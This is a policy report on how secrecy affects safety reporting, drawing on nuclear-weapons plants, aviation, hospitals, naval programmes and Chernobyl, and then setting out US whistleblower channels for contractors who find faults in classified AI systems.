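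Many residents did not believe the result. One exposed resident, whose whole family had thyroid disease, describes her shock in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the Advisory Committee judged that, across government radiation experiments as a whole, the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failures to be honest with the public.

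### Casey Ruud and Ed Bricker

Casey Ruud audited safety at Hanford for Rockwell, which ran the plants there. In 1985 and 1986 he found improperly stored nuclear material, incomplete inventories and unrecorded equipment changes, and he twice called for two plutonium plants to be closed. Rockwell kept the plants open and did not release the audits. On 29 September 1986 workers transferred concentrated plutonium solution without first disconnecting a pipe to another tank, where the solution could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Six closed valves kept the solution from reaching that tank. This near miss was one of 54 "criticality" incidents at Hanford in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Breach Closes A-Plant at Hanford*.

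By then Ruud had given his findings to The Seattle Times. The Energy Department shut both plants on 8 October, days after the newspaper published the findings. The near miss and the publicity came so close together that it is hard to say which did more to prompt the shutdown. The department had rated Rockwell's performance "very good" in July. The Los Angeles Times' *DOE Delays Restart of Plutonium Production* reports that a department review later confirmed Ruud's audits, which the department had not known about until the leak.

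Westinghouse, which replaced Rockwell in 1987, laid Ruud off in early 1988. Congress had cancelled the project he was working on, which could have explained the layoff, but a Labor Department investigator concluded that the company had wrongly dismissed and harassed him. He received a settlement and took a job at a weapons plant in South Carolina, where he said Westinghouse managers forced him out again. In 1994 the Energy Department hired him to oversee Westinghouse's work on Hanford's waste tanks, according to The Seattle Times' *Whistle-Blower Becomes Watchdog* (1994).

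Ed Bricker, a worker at one of the two plants, had complained earlier and mostly through official channels. He told managers that blueprints did not show new pipes and valves, that staff handled plutonium behind windows they could barely see through, and that uncertified operators were working in the control room. One manager called him a crybaby. In March 1986 he left a phone message with a safety complaint for the Energy Department's manager at Hanford, who was supposed to keep it confidential but instead called the president of Rockwell.

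Bricker spoke to a reporter in January 1987. The Seattle Times' *The Plot To Get Ed Bricker* (1990) uses internal memos to describe what followed. Rockwell's general manager ordered a plan for Bricker's "timely termination", and a security official named the operation "Special Item - Mole". Security staff visited his friends and recorded who he gave an envelope to on the way to an ambulance. Public relations staff listed possible responses to his interviews, the last of which was to find out whether he was right. When Westinghouse took over, its senior managers ordered a halt to the operation, but their subordinates continued it and had filled 11 volumes by March 1989.

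The Energy Department's inspector general was supposed to investigate the harassment, but memos show that his local staff shared sensitive information with Bricker's opponents and assured them that no case would follow. In 1990, the Labor Department found that both companies and the Energy Department had violated Bricker's rights. A federal judge nevertheless threw out his $30 million lawsuit the following year, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

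Classification explains little of this directly. Newspapers printed Ruud's findings, and the government responded by asking him to join its review, which it probably would not have done if he had leaked important secrets. But Hanford's secrecy had produced a security force whose job was to find spies, and the man who ran the operation against Bricker had once led that force. One colleague called Bricker a "spy for the government" because he had gone to Congress. A site can keep such habits, and the staff who enforce them, long after the information is no longer secret.

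### Hanford after the Cold War

Hanford no longer makes plutonium. Its main task is managing 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and little of that work is classified. If classification had been the main cause of the silence, safety complaints should have become much easier to make.

Walter Tamosaitis led research for URS, a contractor on a plant that would turn Hanford's waste into glass. In the summer of 2010 he warned that the plant might not mix the waste well enough to stop plutonium or flammable hydrogen from building up. Managers were trying to declare the mixing problem solved by a deadline, and they took him off the project within days of his warning. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside board Congress created in 1988. In June 2011 the board found that the Energy Department and its contractors had discouraged technical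 dissent, especially when it threatened the schedule or budget, and that his removal had sent a warning to other staff. The department accepted the board's recommendation but disputed some of its findings.

URS laid Tamosaitis off in October 2013 and denied that this was retaliation, according to Northwest News Network's *Let Go, Hanford Whistleblower Readies For Upcoming Court Battles* (2013). *Hanford Contractor Fires Prominent Whistleblower* (King, 2014) reported that the company later fired Donna Busche, a senior safety manager at the same plant who had to approve construction before it could go ahead. In 2015, URS paid Tamosaitis $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit.

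These cases show that money and deadlines can suppress safety concerns even when almost nothing is classified. They cannot show how often this happens, because engineers whose managers listen to them do not become famous as whistleblowers. The Seattle Times (2019) counted Busche among hundreds of Hanford whistleblowers over the decades, which might mean the site was unusually bad or its staff were unusually willing to speak up. Hanford is also an imperfect test of openness, because its contractors and supervisors inherited the customs of a secret plant.

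### Savannah River

Du Pont built and ran the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, where reactors made plutonium and tritium for weapons from the 1950s. On 30 September 1988 two congressional committees disclosed a 1985 memorandum in which a Du Pont scientist listed the 30 most significant reactor incidents since 1957. They reportedly included a rod that melted in 1970, contaminating part of a reactor building, and a restart in 1960 in which power rose dangerously fast. Senior safety officials at the Energy Department in Washington said they had not known of these incidents. Du Pont replied it had reported them to the government's local office at the time.

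If Du Pont was right, it kept records and passed reports to the local office, which did not send them on to Washington. Classification alone cannot explain that, because senior officials in Washington had clearances and were responsible for supervising the plants. Need-to-know rules could have kept a particular report from a particular official, but they are unlikely to have kept thirty reports over three decades from everyone responsible for reactor safety. The more likely cause is weak supervision. The local office was responsible for production as well as safety, so it had little reason to send bad news to headquarters, which seems not to have asked for it.

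Officials in Washington also faced no outside pressure to ask, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over the department's reactors. Some staff did record minor failures. Hanford's "unusual occurrence reports" included a 1980 evacuation drill in which workers ran out to two buses and neither would start, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). But reports filed in Richland, Washington, were of little use to operators in South Carolina.

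Secrecy better explains why the public did not know. Energy Department officials blamed a habit, dating from the Manhattan Project, of treating any disclosure of an accident at a weapons plant as harmful to national security. That explanation was convenient for them because it blamed people who had retired long before, but it fits the AEC's conduct in the 1940s. Secrecy may also partly explain the weak supervision, because officials who expect no questions from the press or Congress are under less pressure to ask their own.

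The silence may have done practical harm. In August 1988, operators restarting a Savannah River reactor found that it was not behaving as expected and continued without finding out why. They should have learned caution from the 1960 restart. But they may have known about it and ignored the lesson, so the episode does not prove that wider reporting would have helped.

### Where the information stopped

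Reports on Hanford's iodine releases reached the people who could reduce them, but secrecy kept the reports from people living nearby. Ruud's audits stayed with his employer until he leaked them. At Savannah River, the reports apparently reached the local office but went no further. Classification was a strong barrier only between the government and the public. Inside the system, reports stopped with people who had production targets to meet and had to decide whether to pass them on.

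The time that outsiders had to wait does seem to have fallen as less of the work was secret.

| Problem | When it arose | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine releases, Hanford | 1944–47 | 1986 | About 40 years |
| Green Run, Hanford | 1949 | 1986 | About 36 years |
| Reactor incidents, Savannah River | 1957–85 | 1988 | 3 to 31 years |
| Ruud's findings, Hanford | 1985–86 | 1986 | Under two years |
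| Tamosaitis's warning, Hanford | 2010 | 2010 | Weeks |
| Plutonium exposure of 31 workers, Hanford | June 2017 | October 2017 | Four months |

The 2017 dates come from Clouse (2017), *Delay in details of plutonium release at Hanford questioned*. The trend is suggestive, but it can't be attributed to declining secrecy alone, because the safety board and the press were also watching Hanford by the time of the later cases. The table also omits problems that nobody has discovered yet, and there has been less time to discover recent ones.

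The failure at Savannah River could happen again with classified AI even if users reported every fault, because a unit's command might see no reason to pass the reports on. During their production years, neither Hanford nor Savannah River had an independent overseer who could both read the secret reports and demand the missing ones, so their records cannot show how much difference one would have made.

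## Comparisons between safety systems

Comparisons with other organisations come closer to isolating the effect of secrecy than the weapons plants' records, which cannot separate it from other influences. Some civilian safety systems changed who could see a report and counted the reports filed before and after the change. A few military programmes have kept their technology secret while requiring staff to report even trivial faults.

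### Denmark's 2001 law

Until 2001, Danish pilots and air traffic controllers who reported a mistake could be prosecuted, and the press could request the report. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what its reports contained. Airlines complained, and the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* by Christensen (2007), one of the regulator's directors. In 2000, the chairman of the controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members kept quiet. Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

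Denmark's new system made it an offence not to report. In return, nobody could prosecute or discipline people for incidents they reported within 72 hours, unless the case involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Reports became exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who broke their confidentiality could be punished. At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The investigators may name a reporter to management only in cases of diminished competence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

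Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. GAIN Working Group E, an international group that promotes safety reporting in aviation, counts this among the benefits of protecting reporters, but most of the 980 concerned kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. The best like-for-like figure is for losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow; reports of these roughly tripled. Pilots' reports rose by over 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

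The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned a take-off when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then filed half as many incident reports, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal.

| Change | What was counted | Result |
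|---|---|---|
| Danish regulator forced to disclose reports, 1997 | Reports to the regulator, 1998 against 1996 | Halved |
| Dutch controllers prosecuted after the 1998 incident | Controllers' incident reports | Halved |
| Danish law protects reporters, 2001 | All controllers' reports | 15 to 980 |
| Same law | Losses of separation reported by controllers | 15 to 40–50 |
| Same law | Pilots' reports of operational problems | Up over 75% |

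The 2001 figures cannot be credited to confidentiality alone, because Denmark introduced immunity, a legal duty to report and a new investigation department at about the same time. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about the effect of publicity, since disclosure was the main thing that had changed, although it compares only two years in a small country. It supports the argument that people are more candid when their reports are kept out of the newspapers. But Danish confidentiality was designed so that the lessons could still be shared. Naviair invites safety officers from the major Danish airlines to meet twice a year and discuss what the reports have shown. Classification might well have prevented these meetings.

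More reports do not necessarily make flying safer. Christensen's best evidence that more reporting improved safety concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Analysis of the reports traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator ran a safety campaign. Incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to nine in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, close to the total for 2002, so there is no sign of a general loss of interest in reporting, though private pilots may have stopped reporting incursions.

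### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and the company warned all its pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines, according to NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. A fault report about a classified AI system might similarly stay within its security compartment, although United was not trying to keep anything secret.

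The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided that the country needed a shared system for reporting safety incidents, but realised that pilots would not admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore paid NASA, which had relevant expertise and no power to punish anyone, to run the system from April 1976. NASA's analysts may phone a reporter with questions before they remove the identifying details, return the strip of the form with the reporter's name and destroy the original report. In 2012 the programme's director said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports (Wood, 2012, *ASRS marks 1 million reports*).

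NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. This shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but it is weak evidence of what share of incidents they report. NASA has no count from before the system existed, and people can now file online or through their airline's own programme. Pilots also have a selfish reason to file, because the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation if they report it within ten days and have had no other violation in the past five years. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample.

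The number of warnings NASA sends to people who can fix a hazard may be a better measure of usefulness. By April 2026 it had issued more than 8,150 warnings from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). After a 2023 warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA cannot order such fixes, so it relies on airports, airlines and the FAA to make them, and on its newsletter to tell everyone else about hazards.

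### How much hospitals miss

Neither aviation system can measure how many incidents went unreported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated this for hospitals. His investigators randomly sampled 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the records, and doctors reviewed the suspicious cases and found 302 instances in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported each one.

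*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) reports that hospitals' systems had captured 40 of the 293 events for which hospitals responded, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Hospitals may have lost some records in the two years before investigators asked, so the true percentage could be somewhat higher.

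Hospital administrators thought that staff had not recognised 62% of the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Fear therefore does not seem to have been the main problem. Staff reported every patient fall but only one of 17 catheter problems. A language model's wrong answers probably resemble the catheter problems more than the falls. None of the hospitals whose administrators were interviewed had a list of events that staff must report. The 40 reported events led to only five policy changes.

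A follow-up study of patients discharged in 2018 found that hospitals had missed 49% of 299 harm events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The improvement over the earlier study may be smaller than it looks, because the follow-up also credited hospitals with events caught by other surveillance systems. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals still investigated few of the events they knew about.

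American hospitals protect patients' privacy and worry about lawsuits, but they are not secret organisations. They still missed between half and six-sevenths of the harm they did. A classified unit that reported 30% of its AI failures would therefore have a poor record, but not clearly a worse one than a hospital's. Measuring the unit's actual reporting rate would require someone with access to its logs to review them as the doctors reviewed patients' records.

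### Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. The reactor designs are highly classified. The programme has operated reactors since the 1950s without a known reactor accident, although it was under the same secrecy laws as Hanford and Rocky Flats and, for much of that time, the same parent agencies.

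The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended the Naval Reactors programme to NASA as a model. It praised the programme for encouraging minority opinions and bad news, and for putting technical recommendations and decisions in writing. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. The programme also taught its staff about disasters elsewhere, and more than 5,000 staff had attended a seminar on the Challenger accident. Its director serves for eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post, and controls the reactors from design to disposal. A director who receives a fault report can therefore have the fault corrected across the fleet, and will probably still be in charge if the correction fails.

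*Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), a review of the programme by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found adequate procedures for protecting workers and the public from radiation, and an internal oversight system in which staff reported even the slightest deviations from the rules. The GAO also considered whether officials were classifying too much, and saw no sign that they did so routinely. In testimony that April, it said that exposure records and incident reports at the sites it visited showed no evidence that anyone had exceeded the annual radiation limit.

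These are good results, but outsiders had rarely been able to contradict them. GAO noted that Naval Reactors had historically been exempt from most oversight. Environmental agencies had only recently gained access to some sites, and the programme consulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voluntarily. The auditors' conclusion about radiation doses also depended on the programme's own records, which would not include any exposure that nobody recorded. Staff sometimes falsify records. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine Hampton after discovering that sailors had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and invented the results. The Navy caught this itself, which is to its inspectors' credit, but outsiders can't tell how many similar cases they missed.

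SUBSAFE covers a different danger on the same submarines. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy set up the programme that year to keep water out of its submarines and help them surface if it got in. The court of inquiry's records stayed secret for decades, and the Navy began releasing them in 2020 only after a retired submarine captain sued. Shipyards and designers received new requirements within months, without having to wait for the records to become public.

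A SUBSAFE submarine cannot go to sea without a certificate, which the Navy grants only on what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a test result or measurement. An engineer's assurance is not enough. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a safety requirement, because a separate technical authority decides what is acceptable and a third group checks the evidence. Teams also audit the shipyards and each vessel. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

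That is unusually strong evidence, because even a very secretive navy would struggle to hide the loss of a submarine and its crew. Better designs and training probably deserve some of the credit. The programme's paperwork is less reliable than its record at sea suggests. From 1985 to 2017 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength test results for more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. Three decades of audits missed the fraud, which was discovered when a colleague noticed altered test records. No submarine is known to have failed as a result, but the Navy had to work out afterwards which hulls contained the steel.

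### Two investigations of every serious crash

In military aviation, some information about an accident can be kept confidential while other information is made public. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally convenes a safety board solely to prevent another. The board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what witnesses tell it to discipline anyone. The board's analysis is privileged, meaning that the Air Force can withhold it from courts and the public even if it is unclassified. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release such confidential witness statements.

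A separate accident board then investigates and writes a report that the Air Force gives to the victims' families and the public. This board receives the physical evidence and other facts from the safety board, but not the confidential testimony, and it questions witnesses again without promising them anything. The arrangement takes time and money, and the boards may disagree about the cause without the families knowing. But it avoids the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim described, because the Air Force runs a separate system for each.

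Protecting witnesses has not ensured that the military services share lessons from accidents. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, had a gearbox failure and crashed off Japan, killing eight people. The public accident report found that the office managing the aircraft had not adequately told the services about known risks. In December 2025 the GAO reported that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, which all fly Ospreys, did not routinely share information about hazards and accidents. Most of that information was not secret. Services using the same AI model could likewise fail to share information about its hazards and accidents, and classification could add further barriers.

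### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975, fuel in the first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power plant overheated and ruptured. The Ukrainian historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it the largest accident before Chernobyl and a precursor to it. Both plants used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design that could become dangerously hard to control when too few control rods were in the core.

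Some of the lesson did reach operators. After the accident the authorities added two limits to the operating rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods remained in the core, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. But staff at Chernobyl and other plants believed the limits were meant to help them keep power evenly distributed through the core.

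The much more important reason for keeping a minimum number of rods in the reactor was that the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. If almost all of them had been withdrawn, pushing them back in to stop the reactor could briefly increase its power. On the night of 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators let the margin fall to about eight rods during a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded. They had broken a rule, but they probably thought they were risking uneven power and did not know that the shutdown system had become dangerous.

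Soviet officials initially blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the plant's operators, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group largely accepted their account in 1986. After new information came out, the group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), known as INSAG-7. The report's foreword lists "the lack of feedback of operating experience" among the critical factors, along with unclear lines of responsibility and poor communication between designers, operators and regulators.

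Secrecy was part of this, but how large a part is hard to say. The blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least 13 serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before 1986 and states that officials treated all of them as state secrets, withheld even from the industry's own managers and operators. That is too sweeping, since operators did receive the new limits. The designers also knew about the danger. The Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant's *Reasons and scale of the accident* states that the reactor's shortcomings were known long before the accident and that there were plans to upgrade it. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania demonstrated the power increase in 1983, and the designers wrote to other plants promising changes that they had not made by 1986. Complacency and cost could explain the delay. Secrecy better explains why Chernobyl could receive a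 rule without an account of the accident that prompted it, because explaining the rule would have meant describing the accident.

Classified AI could easily produce the same kind of partial lesson. A developer that learned of a failure in a compartmented program might tell its other military customers to keep documents below a certain length, without being allowed to say why. Users who thought the limit was meant to save computing time would ignore it when they were in a hurry.

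### United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements. The Air Force refused. It first argued that releasing accident reports would discourage witnesses from being frank, and later added that releasing this one would harm national security. It would not show the report even to the trial judge in private, so he ruled for the widows.

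In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, without reading the report. Its ruling established the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court to protect national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge should examine the claim more closely when a party has a greater need for the evidence, but no need can override the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The widows settled for a total of $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded.

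The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own technical orders required. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families went back to court, claiming that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court to avoid paying for its negligence.

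A federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the claim in September 2005. To reopen the case after half a century, the families had to show deliberate fraud on the court, a very demanding standard. The judges thought the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as a truthful warning that the report might reveal something about the mission or the workings of the B-29. In 1950 even an innocuous detail might have seemed useful to the Soviet Union. The court did not need to decide whether the report contained secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

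The secrecy probably did little to stop the Air Force from learning from the crash, because its investigators had written a candid report and it already knew about the fire hazard that the heat shields were meant to reduce. But the widows lost the chance to hold the Air Force accountable for leaving the shields off. A contractor's family who sued over a failure of classified AI would face the same privilege, and the agency might have an equally candid report.

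### Reporting lines, shared lessons and outside checks

These comparisons do not support the idea that secrecy by itself stops people from reporting incidents. Naval Reactors is more secretive than any hospital, yet its staff apparently report far smaller faults than hospital staff do. The comparison is rough, because the Navy selects and trains its reactor staff unusually carefully and gives them one well-understood technology. Naval Reactors also became a model because it succeeded, and a secret programme with poor reporting might never attract enough attention to be studied.

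Who receives a report seems to matter more than whether it is secret. In the Navy, reports go to a headquarters that understands the reactors and can order a change, while Danish controllers report to investigators who can't punish them. The Soviet designers understood the reactor as well as anyone, but acknowledging the fault meant admitting that they were responsible for it. A commercial model on a classified network has no equivalent of the Naval Reactors director. The developer, the platform company and the military unit share responsibility for it, and none of them can require the others to act on a report.

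Both secret and open organisations have failed to pass on safety lessons. United's warning never reached TWA, and the military services did not properly share what they knew about the Osprey. State secrecy makes sharing harder and, as at Chernobyl, may remove the explanation that makes a warning persuasive. SUBSAFE avoided this by giving everyone who built submarines the same requirements while the inquiry behind them stayed classified. That worked because the people who needed the lesson already held clearances or could follow a specification without knowing any secrets. Engineers who train language models, however, often need to see the exact input that caused a failure.

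Even the best secret programmes look weakest on independent checking. Naval Reactors mostly inspects itself, and SUBSAFE's auditors trusted a foundry's test results for 32 years. Complaints have sometimes brought in outsiders. GAO (1980), for example, examined 17 allegations of safety violations that two former instructors made about a naval reactor training site in Connecticut. The instructors could take their concerns to Congress's auditors, but a person who knows of a fault in a classified AI system must first find someone allowed to hear it.

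## Whistleblower channels for classified information

Suppose an engineer at an AI company holds a Top Secret clearance and supports the company's model on a classified network. She discovers that the model ignores corrections that appear near the end of very long files. It still lists one man as a threat, although analysts cleared him weeks ago, and a military unit uses its lists to plan raids. Nobody has broken a law. The unit's staff promise to look into the fault after the current operation, but she fears that someone may die before then.

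The law that protects her depends mainly on her company's customer. If the company works for an ordinary part of the Pentagon, such as a regional military command, she is covered by section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. If it works for an intelligence agency, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, she is covered by section 3234 of title 50, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*.

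| | Pentagon contractors (section 4701) | Intelligence contractors (section 3234) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers without lawbreaking | A "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", or gross mismanagement of a contract | The same kind of danger, or any mismanagement |
| Telling her own boss | Protected if the boss is responsible for dealing with misconduct | Protected |
| Telling Congress | Any member, or a representative of any committee | The intelligence committees and their members |
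| Who handles a claim of reprisal | An inspector general investigates and the agency head decides | The president decides how to enforce the law |
| Taking the employer to court | Yes, if the agency head refuses relief or takes too long | The section creates no such right |

Pentagon contractors clearly have stronger protection, because a jury may eventually hear the case and no employment agreement can waive the right. Some people may have neither protection. Section 4701 excludes the whole intelligence community, including the intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force. Section 3234 names only six agencies, and these branches are not among them, although the president can add others.

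Neither section requires her to show that anyone broke the law. But the sections do not define "public", so a lawyer for her employer could argue that a danger to soldiers, or to a foreigner whom the model has misidentified, is not a danger to public safety. She needs only to reasonably believe that it is. She could also describe the unit's delay as mismanagement, which would be easier under section 3234 because that section does not require the mismanagement to be gross.

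### Her supervisor and her company

An engineer's supervisor is the obvious first person to tell about a fault in a model, and often the best, because he may be able to get it fixed that week. Since 2022, the law for intelligence contractors has protected reports they make in the normal course of their duties. Without that protection, if an engineer's job is to find faults, her employer could argue that reporting one was not whistleblowing.

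But the protection covers only lawful disclosures. If her supervisor lacks access to the compartment, she breaks security rules by describing the files to him and may lose her protection. The same is true if she describes them to the company's safety researchers or lawyers who lack access. She can tell them that the model has a serious fault on a system she cannot discuss, and she can ask the agency to give one of them access, but an agency that wants the fault kept quiet can refuse.

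The contractor may also want to keep the agency, its customer, happy. Both laws forbid a contractor to punish a whistleblower even if an agency official requests it, unless the request is a binding order within the official's authority. An agency that can lawfully order the contractor to take her off the contract can therefore have her removed without the contractor breaking either law.

### Inspectors general

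An employee whose company does nothing about a safety concern can go to an inspector general, who can lawfully hear all of it, including the classified details. Staff and contractors of the NSA and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies can report to the Pentagon's inspector general or their own agency's, under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*. Anyone who works for an intelligence agency, including a contractor's employee, can also go to the Intelligence Community inspector general, who covers all 18 agencies. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, section 3033 of title 50, gives this official direct access to relevant records. An agency may not refuse a request merely because the material is classified or compartmented.

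Congress made such reports safer in December 2024. A person who no longer has the right clearance can now give classified information to these inspectors general without breaching a nondisclosure agreement, as long as she follows the security procedures. An agency therefore cannot silence the engineer simply by suspending her clearance before she reports. She is still not allowed to take files home to prove her case.

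An inspector general must normally keep a complainant's identity secret but may reveal it if the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. When few people have access to a compartment, the questions investigators ask may identify the complainant. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can stop an investigation by the Intelligence Community inspector general to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

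Inspectors general are also slow and cannot order repairs. In 2020 the GAO reported that completed investigations at six intelligence watchdogs took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the watchdog. By then the unit might have replaced the model or carried out the raid. Inspectors general mostly look for fraud, waste and abuse. They can hire outside experts, but finding a cleared one who understands language models could take a long time.

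### Whether a malfunction is an "urgent concern"

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives people in intelligence work a faster route to Congress through a procedure for reporting an "urgent concern". Congress passed the act after concluding that the lack of a formal process may have kept information from its intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act offered no specific protection from reprisal (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*).

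The engineer gives her complaint to the inspector general and confirms that she intends to tell Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and pass it to the head of the agency (or, for the Intelligence Community inspector general, to the director of national intelligence). That official has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments. The whole process should take no more than 21 days.

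Her complaint qualifies if it concerns a serious or flagrant "problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, so a deficiency can be enough even if no one broke the law. The issue must also be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy. Complaints about false statements to Congress or reprisals for reporting an urgent concern also qualify.

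If an intelligence agency ran a model that kept naming the wrong man from intercepted messages, the fault would probably meet this test, because it is serious and concerns the operation of an intelligence activity. The agency might reply that the whistleblower disagrees with its decision to rely on AI, which is a policy question. She could make that reply much harder to defend by describing only the fault and citing files in which the model missed a correction. A complaint that language models are too unreliable for such work would be easier to dismiss.

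The requirement that the problem involve an intelligence activity is a bigger obstacle. If the same model scheduled aircraft repairs on a secret network and missed a cracked part, the danger could be just as great, but the work would not be intelligence. Military targeting is a borderline case, because intelligence staff may produce the target list while a combat unit acts on it. Near misses are also less likely to qualify, because an inspector general might not consider a wrong name a serious problem if an analyst caught it in time, even though the underlying fault remained.

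Until December 2022, the definition covered only problems that involved classified information and, for complaints to the Intelligence Community inspector general, an activity under the authority of the director of national intelligence. Congress then removed both conditions. The equivalent provision for other inspectors general is still printed with the old definition, apparently because Congress amended the law and then re-enacted an older version of it days later. The difference should not matter to the engineer, because her complaint involves classified information.

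### Congress and the press

If the inspector general does not find her complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, she may contact the intelligence committees herself. She must first send the director of national intelligence a statement of the complaint and notice of her plan, through the inspector general. She must then get and follow the director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely. Section 3033 sets no deadline for giving these instructions, and no court can review how the director or inspector general handles the complaint, so a director could block this route by never replying.

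While she waits, she may tell any member of the intelligence committees that she has filed a complaint and when. The member can then start asking questions, but she cannot tell them what to ask about. She might argue that she can give them the details because Section 3234 lists the committees and their members among the recipients of protected disclosures. This would be risky, because the Justice Department has long had constitutional doubts about laws that require subordinate officials to give Congress classified information.

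The engineer has no protection if she takes classified information to a newspaper, and she could go to prison. There are good reasons for this rule. An enemy who read that the model ignores corrections in long files could plant false information in such files. The engineer sees only part of the operation and may not know what her story would reveal. A reporter also cannot repair the model, but an official channel can get the details to people who can. DeVine adds that employees who trust the official process are more likely to use it, and that those who don't may stay silent or disclose secrets improperly.

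The case for official channels therefore depends on whether they work. At Hanford, the Energy Department learned of Casey Ruud's audits only after he gave his findings to a newspaper. The engineer could in principle give a reporter an unclassified warning, such as "the company's model ignores corrections in long files", if she had seen the same fault in the model's public version. But she would have to judge for herself what is classified, and her employer could still fire her for speaking to the reporter.

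### How an agency can end her career without firing her

An agency that wants to punish a whistleblower at a company can suspend or revoke her clearance without having to persuade the company to dismiss her. She could then no longer do her job, and the company might have no other work for her.

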